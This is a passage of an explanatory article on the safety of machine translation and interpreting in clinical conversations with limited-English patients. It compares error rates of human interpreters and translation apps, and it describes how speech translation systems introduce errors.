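# The safety of machine translation in clinical conversations with patients who speak limited English

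## Language barriers in medical care and the people and tools that bridge them

Machine translation automatically converts text from one language into another. Machine interpreting does the same for speech during a conversation, with a phone or tablet saying each person's words aloud in the other's language. Clinicians now use both with patients whose language they do not speak, mostly through general-purpose apps such as Google Translate. Whether that is safe depends on how often the software changes what someone meant, how much the change affects the patient's care, and whether anyone notices it. It also depends on the alternative, which may be a trained interpreter on video or the patient's own child.

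### Who needs language help

A person with limited English proficiency (LEP) does not speak, read or understand English well enough to manage medical care in it without help. Nobody counts this group directly. The US Census Bureau asks people who speak another language at home to rate their own spoken English. According to the notes to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, the LEP total includes everyone aged five or older who answers anything below "very well". This measure is crude because it does not cover reading, and because someone who speaks English "well" may manage a blood-pressure check unaided but struggle in a conversation about chemotherapy.

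By this measure, the health policy organization KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) puts the LEP population at 28.5 million in 2024, or 9% of people aged five and over, up from 25.7 million in 2021. Medical papers still commonly cite 25 million. The 2025 census figures in USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* work out to about 27 million, which would be a slight fall from 2024. Spanish is the main language of 63% of the group and Chinese of 7%, and no other language exceeds 3%. Nearly a quarter of the group, about six million people, speak a language outside the top five.

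Half of the adults with limited English proficiency whom KFF surveyed in 2023 had faced a language barrier in a health care setting in the previous three years. Thirty percent had trouble understanding a provider's instructions, and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or knowing how to take it. These figures probably understate the problem for speakers of less common languages, because KFF ran the survey only in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese (Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues, 2024, *Language Barriers in Health Care*).

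Ireland has the same problem with a different mix of languages. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, most often for Ukrainian, Russian and Romanian (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, made almost 11,000 bookings in 17 months, across 64 languages. St James's has since asked IT companies to quote for a technological alternative to use in urgent moments and short appointments with quick questions about medical history.

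### Interpreting, translation and who does the work

People often use "interpreter" and "translator" as synonyms, but in health care, interpreting means converting live speech or signing, and translation means converting written text. The difference matters for safety because someone can check a translated discharge sheet before the patient receives it, but there is little chance to check an interpreted sentence during a conversation.

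The standard recommendation for patients with LEP is a qualified medical interpreter, someone with proven skill in both languages and training in medical terms and interpreter ethics, who may work in person, by video or by phone. Qualified interpreters do not have to be certified by a national board, and many working interpreters are not. For example, the interpreters tested in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack et al., 2026) had completed one of two recognized four-week courses and worked locally in the role, but none held certification from the National Board of Certified Medical Interpreters. Qualified interpreters therefore vary widely in skill, and they make errors too.

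An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who interprets because they are at hand, such as a relative or a bilingual receptionist. A translation app is the newest option. Without an interpreter or an app, clinician and patient may get by on gestures and whatever English the patient has. Some clinicians rely on their own second language, with mixed results. In *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care*, a survey of US primary care physicians by Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), 40% of respondents spoke with patients in a language other than English, and about a quarter of those rated their command of it as fair or poor.

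### What happens in practice

In *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) pooled studies from English-speaking countries published between 1997 and 2025. Emergency department staff used a professional interpreter in 29% of encounters with patients who needed one. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults, and 33% in the United States and 14% elsewhere. It did not rise over the years. Rates varied so widely that, by the pooled estimate, the rate in another department could be anywhere from 0% to 79%. The 29% average may be a little low, because few of the studies recorded which patients had declined an interpreter or had seen a bilingual doctor.

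Chen and colleagues found that 50% of 230 primary care physicians regularly (always or often) used at least one kind of professional interpreter, and 53% regularly used an ad hoc one. These are shares of doctors, so they cannot be compared with Li's shares of encounters. Only about a third of the doctors approached replied. In the sample, 28% of physicians in private practice regularly used professional interpreters, compared with 68% in large medical groups. The rate was 86% among doctors with ten years of practice or fewer and 30% among those with more than thirty.

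Interpreter use also tends to drop as the visit goes on. In *Use of Professional Interpreters for Patients With Limited English Proficiency Undergoing Surgery*, Cevallos, Lee and Bongiovanni (2024) reviewed the records of 117 patients who had a common abdominal operation at one urban academic hospital in 2019 and 2020. Staff documented an interpreter at least once for 88% of the patients, but at discharge for only 3.4%, and 12% went home with discharge forms in their own language. Staff probably used interpreters more often than they recorded. The forms are stronger evidence because they appear in the record only when a patient receives them.

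Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026) surveyed 443 health and psychosocial workers in Germany and Romania in late 2025 for *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings*. Over the previous three months, 65% had used a translation app with a patient, more than three times the 20% who had used a qualified interpreter. Another 49% had used an adult relative or friend, and 24% had used an underage one. Among the German respondents, many of them paramedics, 38% had relied on a child. Google Translate was by far the most used tool, and 27% of the whole sample had used an app to translate entire conversations. Respondents volunteered or heard about the survey from colleagues, so the percentages may not be representative of health workers in either country.

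### Why the interpreter is missing

Cost is one obstacle to providing interpreters. Imperial College London gives an estimate of £110 million a year for interpreting in Britain's National Health Service. Feinberg and colleagues list tight budgets, poor reimbursement and a limited workforce among the obstacles in American clinics, especially rural and safety-net clinics.

Delay may also be an important barrier. Seventy-eight percent of the physicians in Chen's survey said that limited access to interpreters, the time needed to arrange one, or short visits affected their care at least sometimes. Written translation takes even longer. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* that it takes 90 to 120 minutes at best and usually several days, by which time most emergency patients have left.

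The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) that interpreters for rarer languages are hard to find at any price. In the surgical records that Cevallos and colleagues studied, the odds of seeing an interpreter in the first 24 hours were about three times as high for Spanish and Chinese speakers as for speakers of other languages. Many rarer languages, such as Somali and Burmese, are also lower-resource, with little digital text and speech on which to train software. So the patients who most need machine translation, because they have no interpreter, often speak the languages the software has been trained on least.

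Interpreters also go unused for reasons other than scarcity. Some patients decline them or prefer a daughter or a friend, and 78% of physicians in Chen's study said this affected their care at least sometimes. Others do not know they can ask, although federal law requires most American hospitals to take reasonable steps to provide language help. In California, 23% of people with LEP did not know they had a right to an interpreter (California Health Care Foundation, 2024). Requests may also be falling. *Language Service Cutbacks Raise Fear of Medical Errors, Misdiagnoses, Deaths* (Sánchez and Orozco Rodriguez, 2025) reported that people with LEP had scaled back their requests for language services.

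### Willie Ramirez and "intoxicado"

The best-known case of harm dates from 1980, when Willie Ramirez, an eighteen-year-old baseball player, arrived in a coma at a South Florida hospital. His family, who suspected a hamburger had made him ill, described him as *intoxicado*. A certified interpreter explained in NPR's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life* that the Spanish word "just means that you ingested something" that made you ill. The doctors understood "intoxicated" and sent him to intensive care with a diagnosis of probable intentional drug overdose. He was actually bleeding into his cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A doctor noticed neurological signs two days later, too late to prevent permanent damage. The family and the provider settled for $71 million, to pay for a lifetime of round-the-clock care.

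Much of the detail comes from Gail Price-Wise, who researched the case and whose findings appear in Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016). The mother told Price-Wise that she had spoken to the doctor herself, in broken English, and had said there had been no alcohol or drugs. One of the physicians present came from Bolivia, where the Cuban sense of the word is unknown, so having a Spanish speaker in the room did not prevent the misunderstanding.

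The misinterpreted word was not the only cause. A longer account on the *Health Affairs* blog, which the vendor Canopy quotes in *Intoxicado: What Can Happen With the Misinterpretation of a Single Word*, cites a physical examination that at first pointed to an overdose and complete confusion over the medical history. The claim that Ramirez could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him sooner comes from a lawsuit that ended without a verdict. One case cannot show how common such disasters are, but this one shows how they can happen. The wrong word made sense and fitted the other evidence, so nobody had a reason to question it.

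### Kinds of error and how much they matter

*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites the International Medical Interpreters Association, which defines an interpreter's job as producing an equivalent message that draws the same response from the listener as the original would have. Errors are departures from that equivalence, and most fit one of four kinds. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Take one 5-milligram tablet twice a day with food, and stop if you get a rash."

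| Kind of error | What goes wrong | What the patient hears |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Part of the message disappears | "Take one 5-milligram tablet twice a day with food." |
| Addition | Something appears that the speaker never said | "Take one 5-milligram tablet twice a day with food for ten days, and stop if you get a rash." |
| Substitution | One element replaces another | "Take one 5-milligram tablet twice a week with food, and stop if you get a rash." |
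| Distortion | The elements survive but the relation between them changes | "Take one 5-milligram tablet twice a day, and stop if food gives you a rash." |

"Intoxicated" for *intoxicado* was a substitution.

The kind of error reveals little about the danger. Losing the rash warning could kill a patient on a drug that causes severe allergic reactions and would hardly matter with a vitamin pill. Researchers therefore rate severity separately. Martos and colleagues, who studied written instructions from a children's hospital, had professional translators score each passage from 1 to 5, with low numbers the worst:

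- 1, harms the patient: an asthma plan lost its line about taking rescue medicine.
- 2, impairs care: "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".
- 3, delays care: "limping", a reason to call the cardiologist, came out unintelligible.
- 4, unclear effect: "lethargy" became "excessive sleeping".
- 5, no effect: "the Orthopedic Resident on-call" lost the words "on-call".

Omissions appear at both ends of that scale. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as clinically impactful, and two pediatricians decided when a translator was unsure.

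A clinically significant error is one that raters judge could change care or the patient's understanding of it, and research teams draw that line differently. Feinberg and colleagues asked one experienced clinician for a yes-or-no judgment. "Cyst" in place of "sciatica" counted as clinically wrong, but "fissure" in place of "laceration" did not. Error rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and they reflect opinions about what might happen, since no patient acted on the words.

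### Segments, back-translation and margins

A segment is the stretch of speech or text, from a sentence to a short paragraph, that researchers score as one unit. Martos and colleagues used passages of roughly 30 to 80 words, and Feinberg and colleagues used stretches of speech of 33 to 140 words. A longer segment has more room for a mistake, and a visit contains many segments. If 5% of segments contain an error, independently of one another, a visit of ten segments has a 40% chance of at least one error.

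Back-translation means translating the output back into the original language to check it. In Feinberg's study, professional translators who had not seen the English originals translated each recording back into English, and the researchers compared the two English versions. This method lets people judge translations into languages they cannot read, but an error in the returned English may come from either translation, and a good back-translator can unknowingly correct an error in the first.

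Two other checks work during care. In teach-back, a clinician asks patients to say in their own words what they have understood. In quality estimation, software scores how likely a translation is to be right, without a correct version to compare it against.

A noninferiority margin is the largest shortfall against the comparator that researchers decide in advance to tolerate. Martos and colleagues set theirs at 0.2 points on the five-point scale. A machine passed only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall, the range of values plausible given the data, stayed below 0.2. A machine with a shortfall of 0.1 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 would pass, even though it is worse than the human translator.

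## How often human interpreters make errors

Setting a sensible margin for translation software requires knowing how well human interpreters do. To measure this, researchers record real visits, transcribe both languages, and compare what the doctor or patient said with what the interpreter passed on. Clinicians then judge which differences could affect care. Research teams have found that interpreters, including trained ones, change or drop something dozens of times in an ordinary visit, but the teams disagree widely about how many of those changes could affect care.

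### Spanish-speaking families in pediatric care

Flores and colleagues recorded pediatric visits with Spanish interpreters for a 2003 paper in *Pediatrics*. The interpreters averaged 31 errors per visit, about half of them omissions, according to *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care* (Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2011). Raters judged that 53% of the trained interpreters' errors could affect care, compared with 77% of the untrained interpreters'.

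The team's second study, in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 2012, covered 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc one, and 10 had none. Coders counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% of them, about six per visit, could have clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. Wrong words and phrases, which researchers call false fluency, made up 14% of the professionals' errors and 32% of the ad hoc interpreters', according to the review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (2023).

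The share of worrying errors may have fallen so far between the two papers partly because their ad hoc groups contained different kinds of people. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters on the Accuracy* (2019) suggests this explanation, since about half of untrained interpreters' errors in that emergency department study were important. Differences between the ad hoc groups cannot explain the whole drop, because the share for professional interpreters also fell, from 53% to 12%.

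Among the professional interpreters in the 2012 study, those with more training made fewer errors, while years of experience made no detectable difference. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors could have had consequences, compared with 12% for the others. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially consequential error in every four visits for the better-trained interpreters and four in every visit for the rest. This estimate is crude because it multiplies a median by a share and rests on 20 visits. The study did not randomly assign interpreters to longer or shorter courses, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of person who seeks out more training. Some good hospitals require less than 100 hours. The interpreters whom Jackson and colleagues recorded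 had at least five years of service, but their required course lasted 40 hours.

### In person, by video, or a relative

Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, recorded 32 adult primary care visits at a public hospital clinic in Northern California in 2005. Staff interpreters with 40 hours of training interpreted five visits in person and 22 by video. An adult child of the patient interpreted four visits, and a nurse without interpreter training interpreted one. Coders reviewed the transcripts segment by segment without knowing how each visit had been interpreted. The per-visit figures below are calculated from the published counts.

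| | In person (5 visits) | Video (22 visits) | Ad hoc (5 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments with an error | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| Errors per visit | 26 | 19 | 64 |
| Share of errors rated moderately or highly significant | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Such errors per visit | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5 |

Nearly all of the ad hoc interpreters' extra errors were omissions or cases where they answered a question themselves instead of interpreting it. They left something out in 33% of segments, compared with 16% for the professionals, and answered a question themselves in another 16%, compared with about 1% for the professionals. For example, when a doctor asked a patient how often she had chest pain, the interpreter replied that she had been having it for a week. The ad hoc interpreters were no more likely than the professionals to use a wrong word, unlike the ad hoc interpreters in the Massachusetts emergency departments.

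The serious errors were easy to miss. A doctor said a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told her every four, which could add up to six grams of acetaminophen a day. Another patient said that his chest did not hurt but that he could not breathe, and the doctor heard that he had chest pain. Errors like this one, in what the doctor hears from the patient, can now get into the medical record without the clinician writing them down. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) studied simulated English-Spanish visits in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* and found that software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note copied interpreters' errors into the note.

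Nápoles and colleagues conclude that serious errors were significantly less likely with an in-person professional than with an ad hoc interpreter, but their figures do not support this. The differences between 3%, 7% and 8% were not statistically significant, and the paper gives the adjusted result as an odds ratio of −0.06. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups and cannot be negative, so the printed values are probably logarithms. If so, the odds ratio is 0.94, with a confidence interval from about 0.35 to 2.5, which is compatible with no difference. The data do support their finding about errors in general. The same conversion puts the odds of an error about 70% lower in person and 65% lower by video than with an ad hoc interpreter, in line with the raw counts.

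The clinicians in the room did not notice the difference in quality. On a five-point scale, they rated ad hoc interpreters 3.5, video interpreters 3.4 and in-person interpreters 3.1, differences that could easily be due to chance. The two physicians who later read the transcripts rated the overall quality of the ad hoc interpreters 1.8 and that of the video interpreters 3.2.

Video interpreters thus did about as well as the same staff did in person, but those visits took place 21 years ago, and newer studies of remote interpreting have mostly measured things other than errors. *Remote interpreting in primary care settings*, a German trial, tested whether the service was practical and recorded 183 calls, most often in Arabic, averaging 14 minutes. *Perspectives of Healthcare Providers towards Remote Medical Interpreting Services in Japan* found that staff rated the services broadly positively.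 More recent error rates for human interpreters come mainly from studies that compare them with software, such as the one by Feinberg and colleagues.

The method of interpreting may matter more than the video link. Most medical interpreters wait for the speaker to finish. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks over the speaker, like a voiceover. California Healthline reported in 2007 that this method produced 12 times fewer medical errors in a study by Gany and colleagues. The researchers attributed this to the interpreter having nothing to remember, which would fit the high rate of omissions elsewhere.

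### Routine checkups and intensive care

Jackson and colleagues wanted to record interpreters at their best, so they chose 38 routine visits in 2007 and 2008 at a clinic for immigrants and refugees in the Pacific Northwest. The doctors already knew the patients, and the visits involved no new diagnoses or upsetting news. The 16 interpreters, who worked in Cantonese, Mandarin, Somali, Spanish or Vietnamese, had passed state examinations and received weekly supervision. They still made 31 alterations per 100 utterances, counting as one utterance whatever speech the interpreter had to render at one time. About five alterations per 100 utterances were clinically significant, four of them harmful and one helpful.

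The rate was 22% in Spanish, 35% in Vietnamese and 56% in Mandarin, but one interpreter handled all the Mandarin visits. Jackson and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the gaps between languages is differences in individual skill.

Family meetings in intensive care were much harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues studied ten of them in two Washington State hospitals for a 2008 paper. Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a summary for clinicians, notes that the interpreters held state certification. Jackson reports that 55% of the interpreted exchanges contained an alteration and that 78% of these could have had clinically significant consequences, which is about four in ten of all the interpreted exchanges. The patients were gravely ill and new to the doctors, and the interpreters came from an agency. An interpreter's accuracy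 at a blood-pressure check is therefore a poor guide to how well the same person would interpret a conversation about withdrawing life support.

### Why the rates cannot be lined up

The studies use three different measures: errors per visit, the share of segments that contain an error, and the share of errors that could affect care. Some missing values can be calculated by dividing one published figure by another, as with the 33 for Flores's 2012 study and the 16% for Jackson.

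| Study | Interpreters and setting | Errors per visit | Segments with an error | Errors that could affect care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | Trained and ad hoc, pediatric visits, Spanish | 31 | not given | 63% |
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | Trained, ad hoc or none, pediatric emergencies, Spanish | 33 | not given | 18% |
| Pham and colleagues, 2008 | Certified, intensive care family meetings | not given | 55% | 78% |
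| Jackson and colleagues | Trained, routine primary care, five languages | 35 | 31% | 16% |
| Nápoles and colleagues | Trained and ad hoc, primary care, Spanish | 27 | 30% | 7% |

The number of errors per visit varies little between studies, but the share that could affect care ranges from 7% to 78%. Some of that range reflects real differences, since an error in intensive care can do more damage, but much of it comes from which errors the raters counted. Nápoles's raters used four grades, and the 7% covers only the top two, which leaves out errors they called mildly significant. The average grade was 1.67, where 1 means insignificant and 2 means mild, which implies that about half the errors were mild. Counting those would raise the share to about 60%, close to the 63% in Flores's first study.

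Even with an agreed definition of a serious error, the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose interpreter A makes 20 errors, 5 of them serious, in a visit of 100 segments, while interpreter B makes 15 errors, 3 of them serious, in a visit of 50 segments. A makes fewer serious errors per segment (5% against B's 6%), but a larger share of A's errors are serious (25% against 20%).

| Measure | A | B | Who looks better |
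|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per visit | 20 | 15 | B |
| Segments with an error | 20% | 30% | A |
| Share of errors that are serious | 25% | 20% | B |
| Serious errors per 100 segments | 5 | 6 | A |

B looks better per visit only because the visit was short. B also has the lower share of serious errors, partly because B makes so many trivial ones, which lower the share without reducing the number of serious errors.

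Comparisons between interpreters depend on how errors are counted. In Jackson's study, Somali and Vietnamese interpreters had similar alteration rates per utterance (34% and 35%), but the Somali interpreters made more alterations per visit (59 versus 33) because their visits contained nearly twice as many utterances. In Nápoles's study, serious errors made up almost the same share of all errors for video interpreters (7%) and ad hoc interpreters (8%), but patients with an ad hoc interpreter encountered about four times as many serious errors per visit.

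Later accounts have also confused these measures. In Flores's 2012 study, 12% of professional interpreters' errors and 22% of ad hoc interpreters' errors could have consequences. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* (2012) used these figures to report that ad hoc interpreters make nearly twice as many potentially significant errors. Li and colleagues (2026) cite them as evidence that professionals make fewer errors. Both claims may be true, but these percentages cannot establish either. Jackson's own abstract makes a similar mistake, describing the clinically significant 5% as a share of alterations when the paper's results calculate it as a share of utterances. The paper then calls this 5% an order of magnitude smaller than Flores's 53%, which is a share of errors. Jackson's comparable figure is about 16%.

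Studies also define segments differently. A segment could be anything from a phrase to several paragraphs in Nápoles's study, and from a single word to a few sentences in Jackson's. Nápoles's coders recorded only the worst error in each segment, whereas Jackson's could record several. A fourth measure, the share of visits with at least one error, is even less informative because it doesn't count the errors in each visit. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (Ta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which professional interpreters left out medical information in 35% to 47% of encounters. Nápoles's interpreters omitted something about 18 times in an average visit.

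For a patient, the most useful number is serious errors per visit. In the routine primary care visits that Nápoles and Jackson recorded, trained interpreters made somewhere between one and five serious errors per visit. Comparing an interpreter with an app requires counting serious errors per 100 segments, with both handling the same speech and the same raters scoring both.

### When changing the words helps

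Under the US national standards of practice that Ta and colleagues describe, a professional interpreter renders every message without adding, omitting or substituting anything, so every addition is an error. Yet about a fifth of the clinically significant changes in Jackson's study helped. Most of these added practical details to the doctor's instructions, such as where to find the laboratory or how to get a refill faster. In one visit, a doctor recommended surgery on a patient's second eye. The interpreter translated this word for word, then told the doctor in English that the problem was funding and that the patient had been advised to see a social worker about insurance. A strict coder would code the comment to the doctor as editorializing, but without it the doctor might have assumed that the patient was going ahead with the surgery.

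Helpful changes also explain some of the apparent differences between languages. Somali interpreters made clinically significant changes in 7% of utterances, compared with 5% for Vietnamese interpreters. Both groups made harmful changes in 4% of utterances, but Somali interpreters made helpful changes in 3%, compared with 0.3% for Vietnamese interpreters.

Interpreters' own questions are also hard to score. One interpreter in the study by Nápoles and colleagues, while telling a patient to take two teaspoons of Robitussin twice a day, stopped to ask the clinician, "Two teaspoons two times? Four times a day?" The interpreter was not translating anyone's words, but the question may have prevented a wrong dose. Nápoles and colleagues counted such requests as accurate interpreting. The requests made up 10% of segments with in-person professionals and 12% with video interpreters. If the team had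 coded them as additions, the error rate would have risen from 25% to about 35% in person and from 23% to about 35% by video. Counting questions as errors would favor software that translates whatever it hears and never asks a question.

Doctors seem to want interpreters to do more than translate. Researchers interviewed 11 pediatricians and family physicians for *Physician perceptions of the types of roles interpreters play* (2019), and many described a good interpreter as someone who also manages the flow of the conversation, builds a relationship with the family and explains cultural background. But an interpreter with that freedom can also add false information. Nápoles's recordings contained only 16 additions, but two were serious, a higher rate than for omissions. Relatives may be especially prone to adding things because they know the patient's life. For this reason, the 2019 emergency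 department study recommends choosing relatives who do not live with the patient.

Word-by-word scoring can also miss a loss of meaning. Ta and colleagues analyzed 27 primary care visits in Wisconsin involving Hmong patients, 20 clinicians and four interpreters. The patients tended to describe pain through stories and signaled its severity by stretching sounds, raising their voices and repeating words. The interpreters often summarized the stories and did not convey what the tone meant. Under most coding schemes, an interpreter who gives the correct word for "hurts" has made no error, even if the patient's voice showed that the pain was unbearable and the interpreter left that out.

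### What interpreters do for patients' health

Studies of patients' care are a more direct test than raters' opinions, although they compare kinds of interpreters rather than tracking particular errors. Karliner, Jacobs and colleagues (2007), in *Do Professional Interpreters Improve Clinical Care for Patients with Limited English Proficiency?*, screened 3,698 references up to September 2005 and kept 28 studies, 21 of which separated professional from ad hoc interpreters. They looked at communication (errors and patients' understanding), use of care, clinical outcomes and satisfaction. Professional interpreters were associated with better results than ad hoc ones in all four areas, and appeared to bring the quality of care close or equal to that of patients with no language barrier.

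Individual studies have reported large effects. Li and colleagues cite one in which 93% of patients with professional interpreters understood their care, compared with 18% of those without, and another in which 74% of stroke patients with professional interpreters received all recommended care, compared with 62% of those without. *Is Primary Care Patient Experience Associated with Provider-Patient Language Concordance* (2024) summarizes a 2005 review of 36 articles that reached much the same conclusion as Karliner and found that bilingual clinicians also improved care. In two studies in that review, however, patients with interpreters had less time to voice their concerns because interpreting used up part of the visit.

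These findings consistently favor professional interpreters, which makes sense given what relatives leave out, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. Most of the evidence is correlational, and hospitals that provide interpreters may differ in other ways from those that do not. In Chen and colleagues' survey, for example, doctors in large medical groups used professional interpreters far more often than those in private practice, and large groups may also have more staff and money for other parts of care. *Bridging the Language Gap in Healthcare*, a 2026 narrative review, reports that professional interpreting cut clinically significant errors by about 53% to 75%, mostly in hospital studies of children or general medical patients. The reductions it reports in length of stay and readmissions vary by hospital and with how well interpreters fit into its routine.

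Randomized trials could settle the size of the effect, but Nápoles and colleagues could not randomize their patients because clinic staff considered it unethical to assign anyone to an untrained, ad hoc interpreter when a professional was available by video. They suggest comparing kinds of professional interpreting instead, but that would not measure the benefit of a professional over a relative or a bilingual receptionist.

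## How a machine interprets a spoken consultation and where errors enter

A doctor recorded in the study by Feinberg and colleagues told a patient that if home blood pressure readings ran in the 160s or 170s, "we do need to increase the dose of the lisinopril." The sentence contains a condition, two numbers and a drug name, and a mistake in any of them could leave the patient on the wrong dose.

Many interpreting apps would pass the sentence through a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the recording into written English, a translation model turns the English into, say, written Vietnamese, and a speech synthesizer reads the Vietnamese aloud. The patient's reply goes through a similar chain in the other direction. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces this design from an early system called JANUS to large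 commercial ones from Google and Huawei.

### Chains and speech-to-speech models

Newer models skip the written steps. A speech-to-speech model turns speech in one language into speech in another. A halfway design, the speech LLM, adds an audio component to a large language model so that it can translate from the sound without a transcript.

Each design has drawbacks, which Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hearing to Translate*. Developers can train each part of a chain on large existing collections of transcribed speech and translated text, and can replace one part without changing the others. But mistakes made early in a chain carry into later steps, running several models in sequence adds delay, and the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice. Direct models avoid the transcript but need recordings matched with translations, which are scarce.

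Chains have done slightly better in tests so far. Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems on clean, noisy, accented and hesitant speech. Chains were the most reliable overall, though the best speech LLMs matched or beat them in some conditions. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a Valencia team's entry in an annual contest. The team chose a chain partly because chains had done best there the year before.

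For *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to judge 40 clips from clinical conversations, half translated from English into Chinese and half the other way. The listeners preferred a three-stage chain 70% of the time and the best speech-to-speech model 17% of the time. Each clip had one speaker and lasted 8 to 14 seconds, so the test did not cover interruptions or turn-taking.

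The ranking reversed in *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test on Nigerian languages, where the best direct model and the best speech LLM both beat the chain. The chain probably did worse because the translator compounded the recognizer's mistakes. None of these comparisons included the live translation models that now run in phone apps.

### What late-2026 products use

Google has moved at least part of its Translate app to the newer design. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the app's "Live translate" feature on Android and iPhone uses a speech-to-speech model that covers more than 70 languages. The model talks continuously, a few seconds behind the speaker, instead of waiting for the speaker to finish. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* lists it alongside the company's newer Gemini 3.8 voice models.

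OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a live translation model for developers in May. The model translates speech from more than 70 languages but into only 13. An app built on it could therefore translate some patients' words into English but not the doctor's answers back into their languages. The translated audio and a transcript arrive while the speaker is still talking, according to OpenAI's *Realtime translation*.

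An app can use different translation systems under the same name. Google first offered speech-to-speech translation only on Android phones and planned to add iPhones later, according to its *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*. Feinberg and colleagues tested Google Translate on an iPhone in early 2026, so they probably measured the older voice mode.

Hospitals are also trying products made for health care. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a real-time tool in 10 languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). In October 2026 Equiti, whose Martti service offers human interpreters in more than 250 languages, bought the machine interpreting company Lexi AI (Pennic, 2026, *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models*). It is harder to tell from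 outside which design such products use, but hospitals have reason to ask because chains and speech-to-speech models fail in different ways.

### Sound and turns

Errors can enter before translation begins. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the company's description of its models, warns that language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* adds that loud background chatter and overlapping speakers can make translations ambiguous. Both are common in an examination room, for example when a mother answers for her son while he is still talking.

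Background speech does far more damage than other noise. When Papi and colleagues mixed background talk into clean recordings, the chained systems' quality scores fell by about half, while ambient noise lowered them by only about a tenth. These figures depend on how loud the researchers made each kind of noise, but a conversation behind the next curtain is probably a bigger problem than a humming ventilator.

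The software also has to detect when a speaker's turn has ended. A turn-by-turn app usually treats a long enough pause as the end. Suppose the doctor says "if it's running 160, 170 at home," stops to look at the chart, and then says "we need to increase the lisinopril." If the app splits the sentence at the pause, the second half reaches the patient as an instruction to raise the dose now.

A continuous model starts speaking its translation without waiting for the patient to pause or finish the sentence. Google describes a trade-off between waiting for context and keeping up with the speaker. Starting early can cause errors with negation in Japanese and Korean, which usually put "not" at the end of the sentence, with the verb. The English translation may say "I have chest pain" before the patient reaches the negation. The system can correct a written caption later, but the doctor will already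 have heard the spoken translation.

### Words the recognizer mishears or invents

A speech recognizer chooses words that fit both the sound and what people usually say, so its mistakes tend to be real words that sound like the right ones. *PiDA* (2026) found that most wrong-word errors in Vietnamese came from systematic confusions between similar sounds. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, the recognizer replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded like it, and a language model answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

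Drug names are especially prone to error because they are rare in everyday speech and some differ by only a syllable or two. Hydralazine, for example, lowers blood pressure, while the similar-sounding hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety. Numbers such as "one sixty" and "one sixteen" are also easy to confuse. If a doctor were raising the dose of a blood pressure drug, a human interpreter would probably question a reading of 116, because it would not normally call for a higher dose. Feinberg and colleagues found wrong medication names among the app's errors but did not count errors in names or numbers separately.

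Recognizers can also transcribe words that nobody said, an error called hallucination. Many modern recognizers generate text one piece at a time, based on the sound and the text so far. Silence or noise contains little information about what to write, so the program may continue with whatever text is likely. This could happen during a long silence while the doctor listens to a patient's lungs. In a chain, the translation program translates the invented sentence like any other, and the patient hears it in the same voice as the doctor's real words. Google DeepMind lists hallucination as a possible limitation of its transcription models but does not give a rate.

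### Meaning lost in translation

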